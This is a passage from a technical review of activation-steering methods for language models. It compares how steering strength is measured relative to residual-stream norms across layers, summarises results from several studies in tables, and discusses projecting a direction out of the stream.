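Aparin and Gaintseva compared six steering methods on seven models, always at 75% of the network's depth. Two of them, spherical steering and matched addition, give each token the same cosine similarity γ with the steering direction. Spherical steering then restores the token's original norm, while matched addition leaves the norm larger. At high γ, restoring the norm often led to much higher perplexity and lower MMLU scores. Making the spherically steered activations 20% longer lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 0.7 and changed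 scores on the steered behavior by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation can hold more information besides the steered concept. Normalization suggests a more specific explanation. The next block receives the same normalized input whatever the activation's length, so length can matter only when the model adds later writes to the stream. At γ = 0.7, spherical steering shrinks the part of a typical activation outside the steering direction to about 71% of its original length, assuming the activation had little of that direction to begin with. Later writes of the usual size would then be larger than normal relative to the remaining content. Making the steered activation 20% longer raises the 71% to 86%, and plain addition keeps it at 100%.

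### Strength limits based on capability

Another way to set the strength is to decide how much damage to the model is acceptable. After choosing a layer for each behavior, Raj looked for the coefficient with the largest effect that kept the estimated drop on each of three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then tested the chosen settings on new examples. Four models, seven behaviors and two directions gave 56 cases for each limit.

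| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with a usable coefficient | Settings that also held up on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The steering effects were reliable. Steering changed the probability of the answer that matches the behavior by an average of 0.125 on the examples used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Most failures at the strictest limit came from the benchmarks, although Raj cautions that his conservative statistical test may exaggerate them. Even with three benchmarks protected by the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10.2 points, though the decrease was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases.

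Raj also reports the relative steering strength of each setting:

η = |α| · ‖v(l)‖ / mean‖h(l)‖

Across all four models, η had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the increase in loss on Wikipedia text. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 to 0.91. The strong overall correlation suggests that η has a similar meaning in different models. It provides little evidence about whether η is comparable between layers, because the chosen layers within a model were never more than four apart.

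As a control, Raj scaled random vectors until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence as the steering vector. These random vectors had almost no effect on the target behavior, so general disruption does not explain the success of CAA. Researchers could make a layer sweep fairer in the same way, by choosing the strength at each layer that produces the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts, then comparing the effects on the target behavior. Raj selected the layer before considering capability, so his results do not establish which layer offers the best trade-off between steering effect and capability.

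### The audit of corrected and uncorrected pipelines

Wu and colleagues tested whether larger models are easier to steer toward concepts such as Paris or Einstein. Their uncorrected pipeline added the raw class difference at a fixed layer with a fixed coefficient, then measured the probability of the concept's first token. The effect rose steadily across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the class difference ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient produced different relative strengths.

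The corrected pipeline set the steering strength as a fraction of the residual stream's norm and compared the target concept with a control concept. It chose the layer and strength using some of the concepts and evaluated that choice on the rest. The table shows the share of concepts that passed all the tests, with a fixed layer and strength in the first column and the selected layer and strength in the second. Small differences between the columns mean little because they come from different procedures.

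| Qwen3 model | Fixed layer and strength | Layer and strength chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% |
| 4B | 25% | 79% |
| 8B | 50% | 79% |
| 14B | 25% | 75% |

With selection, the size of the effect showed no significant trend across model sizes. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate increase remains possible.

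Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent trend came from a combination of raw units, the original output measure, and the fixed layer and strength, and that correcting any one of these removes it. Their evidence does not fully support this, because all four pipelines they compared used the corrected output measure. The pipelines differed only in whether the units were raw or normalized and whether the settings were fixed or selected. None had a significant trend, not even the one with raw units and fixed settings, so correcting the output measure was enough. The comparison does not establish whether correcting the units alone would also have been enough. One of the confidence intervals ran from −2.87 to 4.05, wide enough to include a large trend.

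### Whether the best layer moves at matched strength

None of these studies ran the same layer sweep twice, once with a fixed raw coefficient and once at equal relative strength, so it is unknown whether or how far the peak would move. Indirect evidence from several studies points to different depths.

Wu and colleagues ran a sweep at equal relative strength in four models, at six depths from 40% to 90%, and the effect increased with depth. When they searched for the best settings, every Qwen3 model did best at about 80% depth, the deepest of the three options. They did not run a comparable sweep in raw units. Their sweep also used a vector as long as the stream, which turns the stream by 45° if the two are at right angles. The output measure may also favor late layers, because it is based on the probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", which a vector added at a late layer can raise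 directly.

Raj's results instead favor the middle of the network. In a separate experiment, he steered one behavior at seven depths, always with η = 0.20, and measured the effect on the six others. The average effect was about 0.036 at 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 elsewhere. This matches the layers he had selected in his original sweep for three of the four models. However, these are side effects on other behaviors, and the effect in Qwen2.5 could peak at a different depth from the average.

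*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained a steering method separately at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, so the strength could adapt to each layer. Layer 12 gave the lowest loss, and a probe that distinguished preferred from rejected answers was also most accurate there. This is further evidence for steering at middle layers. But the training penalized large steering coefficients. If the penalty was the same at every layer, it may have disadvantaged late layers, which need longer vectors to reach the same relative strength.

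*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much each layer contributes to the shift in the residual stream when a prompt asks for a certain behavior. In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues had chosen to steer at the last layer with a large contribution, or the layer after it, in eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait. Their choice of layer may therefore reflect how the model itself produces the behavior, although counting either of two neighboring layers as a match makes a match by chance more likely.

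Norm growth is unlikely to be the only reason middle layers work well for steering behaviors such as refusal. One could test this directly by steering at every layer with several strengths relative to the residual stream norm, comparing the best result from each layer, and repeating the sweep with raw coefficients.

### What matching the strength does not equalize

Steering vectors with equal strength relative to the residual stream where they are added can make up very different fractions of the final stream. The table assumes the stream norms given earlier (100 at layer 5 and 488 at layer 41) and that later blocks don't change the vector.

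| Layer of injection | Length of a vector with 20% relative strength | Share of the stream's norm at layer 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4% |
| 23 | 44 | 9% |
| 41 | 98 | 20% |

No single unit of steering strength equalizes both the vector's share of the final residual stream and its effect on the direction of the next block's input across layers. Matching strength relative to the stream's norm makes the vector longer in late layers, which favors those layers if the vector affects the output directly. A fixed raw length gives the vector the same share of the final stream at every layer, but changes the direction of the next block's input much more in early layers.

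The number of layers after the steering layer also matters, because later blocks can build on the change or undo it. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at several layers to stop the stream from returning to its unsteered path. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied how models counteract steering. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, this behavior was easier to interpret after steering at layer 33 than at layer 50, possibly because more layers remained to correct the change. The layers were chosen partly for such results, so this is only weak evidence of a general effect of depth.

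The steering vector can also be better at some layers than at others. The difference between two classes of examples may include topic or writing style as well as the intended concept. Xenos and colleagues showed the effect of topic at a single layer by building vectors from examples in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. A method that filters out variation shared with other concepts kept 88% of its original score.

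Xenos and colleagues expressed steering strength relative to each token's norm, which controls a vector's length but not how much of the intended concept it contains. If topic is more prominent at some layers than at others, a sweep across layers will mix differences in vector quality with differences in how easy the layers are to steer. Measuring how well each vector separates new examples of the concept, with topics balanced, would help distinguish the two.

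### Projecting a direction out

Instead of adding a vector, a researcher can remove the stream's component along the steering direction:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Projecting a direction out of the residual stream requires no coefficient. If the stream vector doubles in length, the component that the projection removes also doubles, so norm growth alone does not change the result.

Projection also adapts to each input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA does not account for how much of the behavior is already present. If the activations for two prompts have components of 2 and 10 along the steering direction, adding −6v̂ changes them to −4 and 4, while projection sets both to 0.

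However, projection can only set the component along a direction to 0, which may not be a neutral value. Suppose ordinary prompts have an average component of 8 along a refusal direction, and harmful prompts have an average of 12. Setting the component to 0 moves ordinary prompts well outside their normal range. Setting it to 8 would avoid this, but the researcher would have to measure the right value at each layer.

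A layer sweep that projects out a direction still changes the stream by different amounts at different layers. If the stream has a cosine similarity of c with the direction, removing the component along it turns the stream by an angle θ with sin θ = |c|, which is about 6° for a cosine of 0.1 and 30° for a cosine of 0.5. The angle depends on how much of the direction the stream contains at each layer, including any offset that all inputs share. Later blocks can also write the direction back into the stream, and an early removal leaves more blocks that can do so.
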